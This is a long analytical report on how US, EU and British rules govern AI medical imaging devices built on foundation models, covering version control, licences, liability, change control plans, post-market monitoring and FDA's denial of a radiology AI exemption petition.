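Downloading the model gives the device maker the most control over versions. The maker can compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and check every installed copy against it. FDA puts great importance on this kind of tight control over a product's software configuration, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance*. However, freezing the file also preserves its faults. If researchers discover a serious one, nobody has a list of the devices that contain that encoder, so each maker has to notice the finding and work out whether it affects their device.

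When a device uses a model hosted by another company, that company can change the model, and therefore the device, without the device maker doing anything. FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The possible responses range from recording the change in the maker's own quality system to getting FDA's authorisation first. A predetermined change control plan might cover some updates, but a maker can hardly describe in advance a change that another company hasn't yet decided to make.

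Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a standalone test every night to catch unannounced changes. Suppose an update alters the device's answer on 1% of scans. The chance that a fixed set of 200 scans includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Comparing the raw scores would be more sensitive still, because an update will usually shift them even where the final answer stays the same. For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, any shift means something has changed. The shift doesn't show whether the new version is worse, and that version would already have processed data from up to a day's patients. The method is also less suited to software that writes free text, because its wording may vary from run to run.

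A better safeguard is for the vendor to promise to keep a version fixed and to give notice before withdrawing it. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers to its questions. If a vendor gave six months' notice and the new version needed clearance, the maker would have about three months to retest the device and prepare the submission.

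Companies such as HOPPR license imaging foundation models to other developers, and their contracts can supply much of what a free download lacks. Hall Render advises companies to look at versioning, audit rights, update notices, incident response and contingency plans. Contingency plans matter because a supplier could go out of business while hospitals still depend on its model. A licence with all of these terms would probably suit a small maker best. Without a fixed version or audit rights, a maker whose product runs on the supplier's servers is in much the same position as with any other hosted model.

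### What open licences allow

Many medical models described as "open" are not licensed for use in commercial devices. RETFound's Creative Commons licence bars commercial use, so the maker of the hypothetical retinal product in earlier sections would need separate permission to sell it.

UNI2-h, a pathology encoder from Harvard researchers, has stricter terms that limit it to non-commercial academic research and also cover models trained on its outputs. A company therefore couldn't avoid the restriction by running UNI2-h privately and selling only a small classifier trained on its features.

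The terms of use for Prov-GigaPath, the encoder underlying EAGLE, are less clear. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, but its developers also state that they don't intend it for clinical use or make it available as a medical device. A lawyer could read that notice as a restriction or as a warning. A device maker would be wise to get written permission before investing in a clinical study, and to check the terms attached to the exact version it downloads.

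These licences also typically provide the model "as is", without warranty. A maker that accepts such terms will find it hard to recover losses from the upstream developer if the encoder is faulty.

### Who pays when an inherited fault harms a patient?

Suppose a company has permission to sell a retinal screening device whose encoder handles photographs from one type of camera badly. The device misses a patient's retinopathy, and the patient loses sight in one eye.

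In the United States, the device maker is the most obvious defendant. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block injury claims under state law, partly because the process tests equivalence more than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that premarket approval blocks most claims about an approved device's safety. Nearly all the AI devices on the FDA's list came through 510(k), so very few makers have that protection.

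The patient would still have to prove that the device was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In many states, a patient claiming defective design must also show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and public comparisons of encoders could identify one. If a pathology company had chosen one of the encoders that scored worst for robustness when a much better one was available on acceptable terms, it would have to explain that choice.

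The upstream developer could also be liable, but this is harder to establish. Under a widely followed American legal principle, a component supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. A university that posted an encoder and never heard from the device maker looks fairly safe on the second ground, and a notice limiting the encoder to research would strengthen its defence on the first. A vendor that helped the maker fine-tune the model would be more exposed.

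The closest precedent is a non-medical case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over her son's suicide after he had used a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims to proceed against the chatbot company and against Google as an alleged supplier of the underlying model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable. The ruling shows that an American court may treat a foundation model as a component, but it is a weak guide to how a medical case would end.

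Doctors and hospitals face a different test, which is whether they took reasonable care. A radiologist who ignored an obvious tumour because the software hadn't flagged it could be negligent. It would be much harder to blame the radiologist for failing to detect a weakness in an encoder that the instructions for use never mentioned. A hospital might be at fault if it skipped local checks or kept using a device after staff had reported problems.

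European law is about to become more favourable to patients under a new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable too, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These powers could matter a great deal when the only evidence about a fault is in an upstream developer's training records.

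The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a device it sells is still liable for defects in the device, so it may have to pay for a fault that began in a university's encoder, with nobody to recover the money from. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability for defective products without requiring negligence, but it is unsettled whether software supplied on its own counts as a product.

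## What do European and British rules require of imaging devices?

A CT triage device needs a certificate from an independent body before a company can sell it in the European Union, and the same certificate currently lets the company sell it in Great Britain. The EU has also passed rules on training data for AI, but they don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. A proposal now before the European Parliament could exempt devices from most of these rules before then.

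Our example is the invented head CT product from earlier, which flags bleeding so that a radiologist opens the scan sooner. We assume its maker built it on an encoder downloaded from a university.

### The product's class in Europe

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm.

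A missed bleed can kill, so a literal reading would put the product in class III. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators, also takes into account how much the software contributes to the decision:

| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software steers care, for example by triage | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
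| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The head CT product is therefore most likely class IIb. If the maker sold it to diagnose bleeds without a radiologist, it would be class III. Using a foundation model does not change the class.

### Clinical evaluation and the notified body

The maker must write a clinical evaluation, which gathers and weighs the evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed. Under EU guidance for software, the evidence should show that the output corresponds to a real condition, that the software processes scans correctly (roughly, analytical validity), and that it finds the condition in the intended patients (clinical validity). For bleeding on a head CT, any radiology textbook is enough to establish the first point.

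The MDR also requires a clinical benefit, but it counts better diagnosis and better patient management as benefits, so the maker doesn't need a trial showing that fewer people die. The maker of a class IIb device doesn't normally need a new clinical study either, because the MDR makes such studies the default only for class III and implanted devices. A retrospective test like Aidoc's could therefore be the main evidence in Europe too.

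Using evidence from another company's product is harder in Europe than in the United States. A European maker that relies on an "equivalent" device needs sufficient access to that device's data, which a competitor is unlikely to share. The two products must also have similar software algorithms. A maker that replaced a conventional network with a foundation model might have to justify the claim that the algorithms are similar, even when comparing the new product with its own older one.

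A notified body then checks the class, the clinical evaluation and the rest of the technical file. Most notified bodies are private companies, and the maker chooses and pays one. The notified body audits the maker's quality system at least once a year, but for class IIb it only has to examine the full file for one representative device in each group of similar products. If the maker already sells a certified triage device in the same group, the notified body might not examine the head CT file before the product goes on sale. FDA, by contrast, reviews every 510(k) submission.

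Device makers have long complained that notified bodies are slow and inconsistent. In May 2026 the European Commission adopted rules to make these bodies' assessments more predictable, according to *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the industry trade association MedTech Europe.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. That includes the head CT product and almost any other software that helps with diagnosis. The main extra duties are:

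| Duty | What it means for the head CT product |
|---|---|
| Data governance | The training and test scans represent the intended patients. The maker records where the scans came from and checks them for bias. |
| Logging | The software automatically records events, such as which version analysed a scan and whether it sent an alert. |
| Human oversight | Radiologists can understand the software's limits and overrule it, and the maker has taken account of their tendency to over-rely on it. |

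Data governance is the most important of these for foundation models. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters. Pretraining fits nearly all of an encoder's parameters, so a literal reading covers the university's images as well as the maker's own. The maker would have to show that images it has never seen were suitable for training a device to detect bleeds. A regulator might accept strong test results instead, but the Act lists training and test data separately, so those results may not be enough.

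Device regulators and the EU's AI Board published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on the two laws in June 2025. It explains that makers can keep one technical file and one quality system for both, and that high-risk status under the AI Act doesn't raise a product's device class. The guidance isn't binding, and the EU has since changed the dates in it.

### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

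A maker that sells the first unit of a device before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must still comply by August 2030. The exemption gives makers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Replacing a flawed encoder with a better one would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption could discourage updates that patients need.

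The Omnibus made several other changes that affect the head CT product:

- By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that makers can skip the matching AI Act duty. These exceptions could cover data governance, logging, human oversight and supplier agreements.
- Notified bodies that certify devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Their designation will depend partly on technology, with one code for machine learning on images and another for generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models. A body with only the first code couldn't certify software that drafts reports.
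- Makers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when no other data would do, subject to strict safeguards. This removes one excuse for having no results by ethnic group.

### A right to information from the upstream developer

The AI Act also covers models that the device maker didn't build. The maker of a high-risk product and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. This rule applies to medical devices from August 2028, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking it.

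Suppliers that release components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Prov-GigaPath has a permissive Apache licence, so its developers would probably be exempt, and a device maker would have no right to an agreement with them. RETFound's licence bars commercial use, and the Commission doesn't regard that kind of licence as free and open-source. Oddly, a company that negotiated permission to use RETFound could therefore have a stronger legal claim to information than one that used the more open Prov-GigaPath.

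### Is an imaging foundation model "general-purpose"?

Whether the exception applies, and whether the upstream developer has its own duties, depends on the answer. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

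The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, which describes RETFound's pretraining well. An upstream developer that advertises one encoder for dozens of diseases would also find it hard to argue that it does only one thing.

But all of those tasks involve medical images, and the Commission's guidelines from July 2025 point the other way. They suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. RETFound outputs only lists of numbers. Its training also falls far short of the threshold. Eight A100 processors (a common type of AI chip) running for two weeks at their theoretical maximum could do at most

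$$8 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 1.21 \times 10^{6} \approx 3 \times 10^{21}$$

calculations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. An image-only encoder of this kind is therefore probably not general-purpose. The guidelines are only indicative, though, and no EU court appears to have ruled on a medical encoder.

A model that drafts radiology reports is harder to classify because it generates text. If its developer trained it only on scans and reports, it may still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. If a company fine-tuned a general language model for the job, the original model would almost certainly count as general-purpose, and its provider would have to give the company documentation. The law would then guarantee more information about a commercial language model than about a hospital's retinal encoder, although the encoder's training images matter more directly to the diagnosis.

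### The proposal to take devices out

The postponement left open whether the AI Act should apply directly to devices. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the laws for each type of product, but the Council, which represents national governments, wanted the AI Act and those laws both to apply, and it prevailed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* explains that machinery makers won an exemption from direct application, while device makers got only the mechanism for avoiding duplicated duties.

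A separate bill could still give device makers what they wanted. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, would revise the MDR and the parallel regulation for laboratory tests. It would also move both from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). For products in Section B, the Act's duties on data, logging and oversight don't apply directly and bind makers only once the EU writes similar requirements into the product's own law.

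The bill would also relax the classification of some devices, end fixed five-year recertification and create quicker routes for breakthrough products, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

None of this is law, because Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to agree on a text. In June 2026 the Council reported that Parliament hoped to vote on its position in early 2027 and that national governments had not finished work on theirs. Parliament has moved faster than that, and its health committee voted on 3 December.

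After the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those checks, and MedTech Europe's members would save money without them. Device makers have a fair point about risk management and quality systems, which the MDR already covers in detail, but their case is much weaker on training data. The MDR has no comparable rules on where training data come from or whom they represent, and this is the largest gap in the evidence for a product built on someone else's encoder.

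### Great Britain

British device law still follows the EU directives that the MDR replaced. It has no equivalent of Rule 11, so the head CT product might be class IIa or even class I, depending on the maker's claims. For class IIa, a UK "approved body" assesses the maker. For class I, the maker declares that its product complies and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and nobody outside the company has to check the evidence first.

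Great Britain accepts devices with the EU's CE mark until 2028 or 2030, depending on which EU law they comply with, and the MHRA has proposed making this permanent. Northern Ireland applies the MDR. Britain has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so a device maker there has no specific duty to account for pretraining data.

The MHRA has been using the AI Airlock to test how its rules should change. In this programme, companies work with the regulator on products that existing rules fit badly, but taking part doesn't give them permission to sell those products. In December 2024, the MHRA chose five products for a pilot, including Philips software that drafts the summary section of radiology reports. The pilot looked at invented statements in generated text, how to explain an output to clinicians, and how to monitor a product after release. Its findings were mainly lessons about testing methods,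 and five products are too few to show how often such software makes mistakes.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent group that the MHRA set up a year earlier, published a broader plan on 10 September 2026. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, the plan recommends faster access to safe and effective AI, continuous monitoring of devices in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients.

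Its most distinctive idea is staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the L-plates on a British learner driver's car. For the head CT product, this could mean starting at a few hospitals that check its results closely. If those hospitals together scan 500 heads a week and 2% show bleeding, they would collect the 203 bleeds needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity in about 20 weeks. That would be better evidence than most products have today, provided that the regulator fixes the pass mark in advance and withdraws products that miss it; otherwise, the first stage would only make it easier to enter the market.

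These are recommendations to government, which has promised a separate response. They don't change what a maker has to do in December 2026.

### Do European versions cover more findings?

Makers sometimes complain that the US versions of their products cover fewer findings than the European ones. The best-known example is Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software, which has a CE mark for 124 findings. Its first US clearance, in 2022, covered only a collapsed lung, though the company has since added other findings.

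The products are not directly comparable, because the European one helps radiologists detect findings and the early US ones only triaged scans. Still, a long list of findings requires a lot of testing under FDA's approach. If a maker tested 124 findings as Aidoc tested 11, and reused scans to the same extent, it would need about 20,000 different scans. European law also requires evidence for everything a maker claims, but it has no equivalent convention of testing each finding against a fixed target.

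The claim is true of some well-known products, but nobody appears to have counted findings across the market. The gap may be closing, since the FDA has now cleared a triage device that checks for 11 findings at once. A longer list is not necessarily better for patients. Even if each of 124 findings had a specificity of 99.5% and the errors were independent, 46% of clear X-rays would get at least one false finding.

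### Is European evidence harder to inspect?

Critics are right that the EU publishes less about a device's accuracy than the US does. FDA's public summary for K252970 gives the sensitivity and specificity for each finding. The MDR requires a public summary of clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, so a class IIb triage product doesn't need one. The notified body's report is private. EUDAMED, the EU's device database, lists a product and its certificate but not the product's accuracy. The AI Act won't help much, because its public register of high-risk systems doesn't cover medical devices.

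Buyers can look for journal articles instead. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), van Leeuwen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked products and found none for 64 of them. A 2025 follow-up found none for about a third of 173 products. That is a clear improvement, but companies can choose which studies to publish.

As with the FDA's files, there may be better studies than the ones the public can see. But a European or British hospital that asks the maker for them has less public information to check the answer against than an American hospital does.

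### The head CT product in three systems

| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | A clinical evaluation, for which accuracy on stored scans may be enough | The same, if the product has a CE mark; otherwise a clinical evaluation under older rules | Substantial equivalence to an earlier device, usually supported by accuracy on stored scans |
| Who reviews it | A notified body, which may examine only a sample of the maker's files | The EU notified body for a CE-marked product, a UK approved body for class IIa, or nobody outside the company for class I | FDA, for every submission |
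| What the public can see | Registration and certificate details | Registration details | A summary with accuracy figures |
| How updates work | The notified body approves significant changes. From August 2028, changes planned at the first assessment won't need a new AI Act assessment. | The body that certified the product approves significant changes; a class I maker decides for itself | A new 510(k) for significant changes, unless an authorised change control plan covers them |
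| Specific rules on training data | From August 2028, unless the EU moves devices to Section B first | None | None that bind the maker, though draft guidance recommends describing the data |

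## Can monitoring after release make up for thinner evidence before it?

Monitoring can quickly catch frequent faults, such as a surge of false alarms, but one hospital might take a year to notice missed cases of a rare disease. Monitoring can therefore replace only some of the evidence that makers now gather before release. In April 2026, FDA rejected a plan to let some radiology AI skip the agency's review in return for monitoring. Four months later, it asked whether a milder version of that plan might suit generative devices.

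### What can change after release

Suppose the invented head CT product flags 95% of bleeds and leaves 95% of other scans unflagged, at a hospital that scans 500 heads a week. Several things could change its results:

- **The patients.** The hospital becomes a regional stroke centre, and the share of scans showing a bleed rises from 2% to 5%. The product now raises about 48 flags a week instead of 34, and half of them are correct instead of 28%, although the software is no better than before.
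- **The scanners.** A new machine produces sharper or grainier images than those in the training data.
- **The device.** The maker releases an update, or the hospital chooses a different cut-off.
- **The model under it.** A vendor that hosts the foundation model replaces it with a newer version.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) reports that many practices find AI performs differently on their own patients than they expected. It wants makers to publish a full version history and keep old versions available, so that a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same scans and see whether an update caused a problem.

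### Predetermined change control plans

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a significant change to a cleared device. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, the median traditional 510(k) took 170.5 days from receipt to decision. A maker with a predetermined change control plan can avoid that wait for specific future changes that FDA has agreed to in advance. Covington notes that FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally gave it that power.

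FDA's guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan to add training data to the head CT product might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it says |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Every six months, the maker may retrain the classifier with up to 20,000 more labelled scans. The encoder and the intended use stay the same. |
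| Test | The new version runs on 400 scans with bleeds and 1,000 without, none of which the developers have seen. |
| Overall limits | The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity must both exceed 90%. |
| Subgroup limit | Sensitivity must not fall by more than 5 points for any brand of scanner, age group or sex. |
| If the new version passes | The maker records the results, tells hospitals what has changed and releases it. |
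| If it fails | Hospitals keep the current version. |

Say the retrained version flags 384 of the 400 bleeds. Its sensitivity is 96%, with a confidence interval from 93.6% to 97.5%, so it passes the overall limit. But on the 60 bleeds from one brand of scanner, it flags 52, while the old version flagged 57. Sensitivity for that brand has fallen from 95% to 87%, so the maker can't release the update under the plan.

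With only 60 scans, the drop could be due to chance. The maker would be tempted to argue this, so the plan has to set the limit before anyone sees the results.

The maker can retrain and try again, but repeated attempts weaken the test. A version whose true sensitivity is only 90% has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing the overall sensitivity limit by luck. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 22%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or replaces the test scans regularly.

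### Could a plan cover a new finding or a new foundation model?

Adding a finding would normally fall outside a plan, because FDA expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use. The plan for a2z's triage product, for example, excludes new findings. Training the head CT product to flag skull fractures would require new test cases and a new reference standard, and radiologists would see more false flags in total.

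Replacing the foundation model is a harder case. The intended use could stay the same, and the maker could run the new version through the same tests. A plan might reasonably allow a named encoder's next release, with a refitted classifier and unchanged limits. Letting the maker switch to any encoder that passes the tests would be much riskier, because the maker chose its subgroups and limits with the old encoder's weaknesses in mind. A different encoder could fail on patients that nobody thought to check.

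Aidoc filed a new 510(k), K251406, for the version of its aortic dissection product that it fine-tuned from a foundation model, which was apparently the cautious choice. According to Innolitics, FDA's August paper suggests retesting a changed generative device on the same capabilities as before, and mentions a change control plan as one way to arrange this.

### How can a hospital notice falling accuracy?

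A hospital can't calculate sensitivity until it knows which patients had the disease. For a bleed, the radiologist's report usually provides the answer within hours. But a lung nodule that both the software and the radiologist missed may not lead to a cancer diagnosis for a year or more. Monitoring therefore relies partly on indirect signs.

| Method | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
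| Input drift: compare new scans with the scans used in testing | A new scanner or file format | Whether accuracy has changed |
| Flag rate: count the share of scans flagged each week | A surge of false flags | Missed cases of a rare disease |
| Sampled expert review: have radiologists check a random sample without seeing the software's answers | Common errors on the hospital's own patients | Rare errors, unless the sample is huge |
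| Repeated benchmark: rerun the same stored scans | A change in the device or the model under it | A change in patients or scanners |

Foundation models make input drift easier to detect because their features often differ depending on which hospital or scanner an image came from, though this is a weakness in diagnosis. Software can compare the features of this week's scans with those of the scans used to test the model and raise an alert when they diverge. Someone still has to find out whether the change matters, because a new scanner may shift the features without affecting any diagnoses.

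Flag rates are easy to track and can reveal gross failures quickly. The Toronto kidney model that flagged every infant in its silent trial would have stood out within days. But flag rates are almost useless for detecting a drop in sensitivity to a rare finding. If one scan in 500 shows the finding, the hospital above sees one case a week. At 95% specificity, the software raises about 25 false flags a week and one correct one. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%, the average number of flags would drop by only 0.1 a week, which would be lost in the ordinary weekly variation of about five flags in either direction.

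### How long one hospital would take

To notice that fall in sensitivity, the hospital has to count missed cases. At one case a week, it collects 52 in a year. Suppose it raises an alarm if the software misses six or more of the 52. If $m$ is the share of cases the software misses, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{52}{k} m^k (1-m)^{52-k}$$

If sensitivity were still 95% ($m = 0.05$), the hospital would get a false alarm about 4.5% of the time. If it had fallen to 85% ($m = 0.15$), the hospital would get a true alarm about 81% of the time. So it would need a year to have a good chance of noticing the drop, and by then the software would have missed about eight cases instead of two or three. For ordinary bleeds, at ten a week, the same rule would take just over five weeks.

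The calculation assumes that the hospital learns the truth about every case. If experts reviewed only a random 5% of its 26,000 scans a year, the sample would contain two or three cases a year, and collecting 52 would take 20 years. Searching radiologists' reports for the finding is much faster, but it counts only the cases that radiologists found. If radiologists have started to trust the software and miss the same cases it does, measured sensitivity will stay high even as real sensitivity falls.

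Pooling results across hospitals makes monitoring much faster. If 200 similar hospitals used the product, together they would see 52 cases in less than two days. If each instead waited a year to reach its own conclusion, the software would miss about 1,040 extra cases in total, although radiologists would still find many of those. Pooling works less well when a fault affects only one hospital, because normal results elsewhere would hide it unless the registry also reported each site separately.

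### Recalls and incident reports

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025), the main study of recalls, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many faults were present at release and that more testing might have caught some of them.

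Recalls are a poor measure of how many devices are faulty. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, but they are probably also used in more hospitals, so more people can notice a problem. A little-used device with a serious fault might never be recalled.

Incident reports have the same weakness. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports in FDA's database for 823 AI devices over more than a decade. Nearly all concerned a handful of products, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The scarcity of reports about imaging AI does not show that it rarely fails.

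The American College of Radiology (2026) explains that radiologists seldom report disagreements with the software because doing so would interrupt their work and hospital systems offer little help with it. Instead, they write the correct finding in the patient's report and move on to the next scan. The College wants a separate, quicker way for hospitals and registries to report poor performance. RSNA wants both hospitals and makers to report deviations directly to FDA.

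### How many hospitals test AI locally?

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 2,425 US hospitals. In 2023, about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. A later federal analysis put the share checking accuracy at about 80% in 2024.

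These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals watch imaging AI. The survey covered models connected to electronic health records, such as those that predict which patients will deteriorate. A hospital could answer yes after checking one model once. Checking a model's accuracy before switching it on also isn't the same as monitoring it for years.

Cost is a large part of the problem. According to the American College of Radiology, US providers get no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions may be able to do this work without payment, but most practices rely on the maker's assurances. Patients at small hospitals would bear more of the risk if FDA shifted evidence-gathering from makers to hospitals without paying for it.

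### The petition to skip FDA review

The Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA in October 2025 to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review (docket FDA-2025-P-5560). The exemption would have covered software that detects, diagnoses or triages findings on scans. A maker with one suitable clearance could have launched further products of these types without a new submission. In return, it would have had to monitor performance after release, let hospitals export the AI's results, and sell only to sites that trained their users.

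FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026) points out that the company's reasoning could have applied to every Class II device, so granting it might have led to many more exemptions.

Harrison.ai bases its case mainly on access to care. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its response to the decision, the company cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It says AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe or Australia. A chest X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may wait hours for a radiologist, and software that checks for more than 100 findings could draw attention to the urgent ones. The company also argues that a maker that has satisfied FDA once has shown it can develop such products properly.

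FDA rejected that inference, saying that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind even the cleared device (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). As an example, FDA cited one product code, a category of similar devices, in which it had put every 510(k) on hold over several years. The reasons always included problems with performance testing or results, and many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software.

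Harrison.ai reads the same figure as a sign that FDA's expectations are out of line with the technology. The figure doesn't show whether that is true, because a hold means only that FDA wanted more information before deciding. It would help to know how often the extra testing led a maker to fix the software, and how often it merely delayed a good product. The company also makes a fair request that FDA count the cases where a maker drops findings in response to the agency's feedback. FDA tracks withdrawn and refused applications but not these cases, so nobody can say how many useful findings American patients are missing.

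The petitioners also argued that these devices had caused few adverse events and that radiologists can readily see when software goes wrong. *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that FDA gave two replies to the first argument: the database doesn't record failures such as false positives as adverse events, and FDA's own review may be one reason for the low number. In reply to the second, FDA gave the example of a suspicious area on a mammogram. The doctor often can't tell whether the software's flag is correct without a biopsy, so a false flag may lead to a procedure before anyone recognises it.

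FDA's argument is stronger. A low count from a database that misses most errors is weak evidence of safety, and the radiologists who would have to notice the errors say they rarely report the ones they see.

FDA also objected that the maker would judge its own product's risk and design its own monitoring plan, which the agency would have no way to assess. It called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health".

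### What radiologists wanted

RSNA opposed the petition outright. It argued mainly that radiology AI tends to fail silently, through a missed finding or a patient left too low in the queue, and that systems for catching such failures after release are still underdeveloped. It said removing review before release would therefore leave almost no independent check. RSNA instead wants change control plans to be mandatory and hospitals to be able to request changes to them. That would tighten the rules for makers that now update their products through ordinary submissions.

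The American College of Radiology took a more conditional position and set out how FDA should modify the exemption if it granted one. Several of its conditions bear directly on foundation models:

- A clearance for a conventional single-task device shouldn't qualify a maker to release a product built on a broad foundation model without review, unless the new product does a similar, specific task.
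- Experience should carry over only between similar kinds of imaging. A maker with a cleared chest CT product could release an abdominal CT product, but one with only a chest X-ray product could not release a chest CT product.
- Makers should publish a summary of each exempted device, because hospitals would no longer have a 510(k) summary to read.
- Makers should sell exempted devices only to hospitals that contribute results to an independent national registry.

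The registry is the most valuable of these, because pooling data makes rare failures detectable in a reasonable time. The College runs such a registry, so it would gain from the requirement, but another body could run one just as well. The condition on experience is less convincing, because building a tool that finds lung nodules doesn't teach a maker how to build one that finds appendicitis. FDA's reasons for denying the petition apply to that case too.

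Harrison.ai wants FDA to accept standalone accuracy tests in place of reader studies, which are slow and expensive. The College moved closer to the company's position on this point, suggesting that reader studies might matter less if only doctors qualified to read the scans unaided could use the software. But qualified radiologists can still rely too much on software.

Accounts of the public response differ. Carey reports that most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. Innolitics' *Sentiment Analysis* (2026) examined 20 submissions and counted six in support, six against and eight in conditional support. Part of the difference may come from how Carey and Innolitics classified letters like the College's. Harrison.ai, which puts the total at 48, says commenters broadly agreed that the United States is behind other countries and needs to act, though they could agree on that and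 still disagree about whether to remove the review.

FDA suggested that manufacturers could get some of what the petition sought through change control plans. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't solve its main problem, the amount of evidence FDA wants for a product that detects many findings. If other current plans exclude new findings, as a2z's does, the company is right about their limits.

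### The trade FDA has floated

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper says the agency might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the maker monitored it more closely after release. FDA would still review each device before release. Monitoring could include rerunning the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift. FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work. MedTech Dive reports that makers would be responsible for the monitoring, although hospitals, insurers and others might have a role.

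Unlike the petition, the proposal keeps FDA as a gatekeeper. It also covers only generative devices, so it wouldn't directly change the rules for image-only triage software.

Innolitics has argued since 2024 for accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. A study before release tests one version on one set of patients, months before launch. Its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers the patients who use the product and continues as conditions change. Innolitics therefore expects FDA to get more evidence at lower cost to makers.

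That argument is persuasive for common errors, but rare ones are better tested for before release. A maker can collect 203 cases of a rare finding from hospital archives and measure sensitivity to within about 3 points before any patient depends on the product. The hospital in the earlier calculation would take almost four years to see that many cases, and in that time patients would be exposed to any faults an archive study would have found. Monitoring also provides evidence only if someone does it, and a maker has less reason to look hard for faults once its product is earning money.

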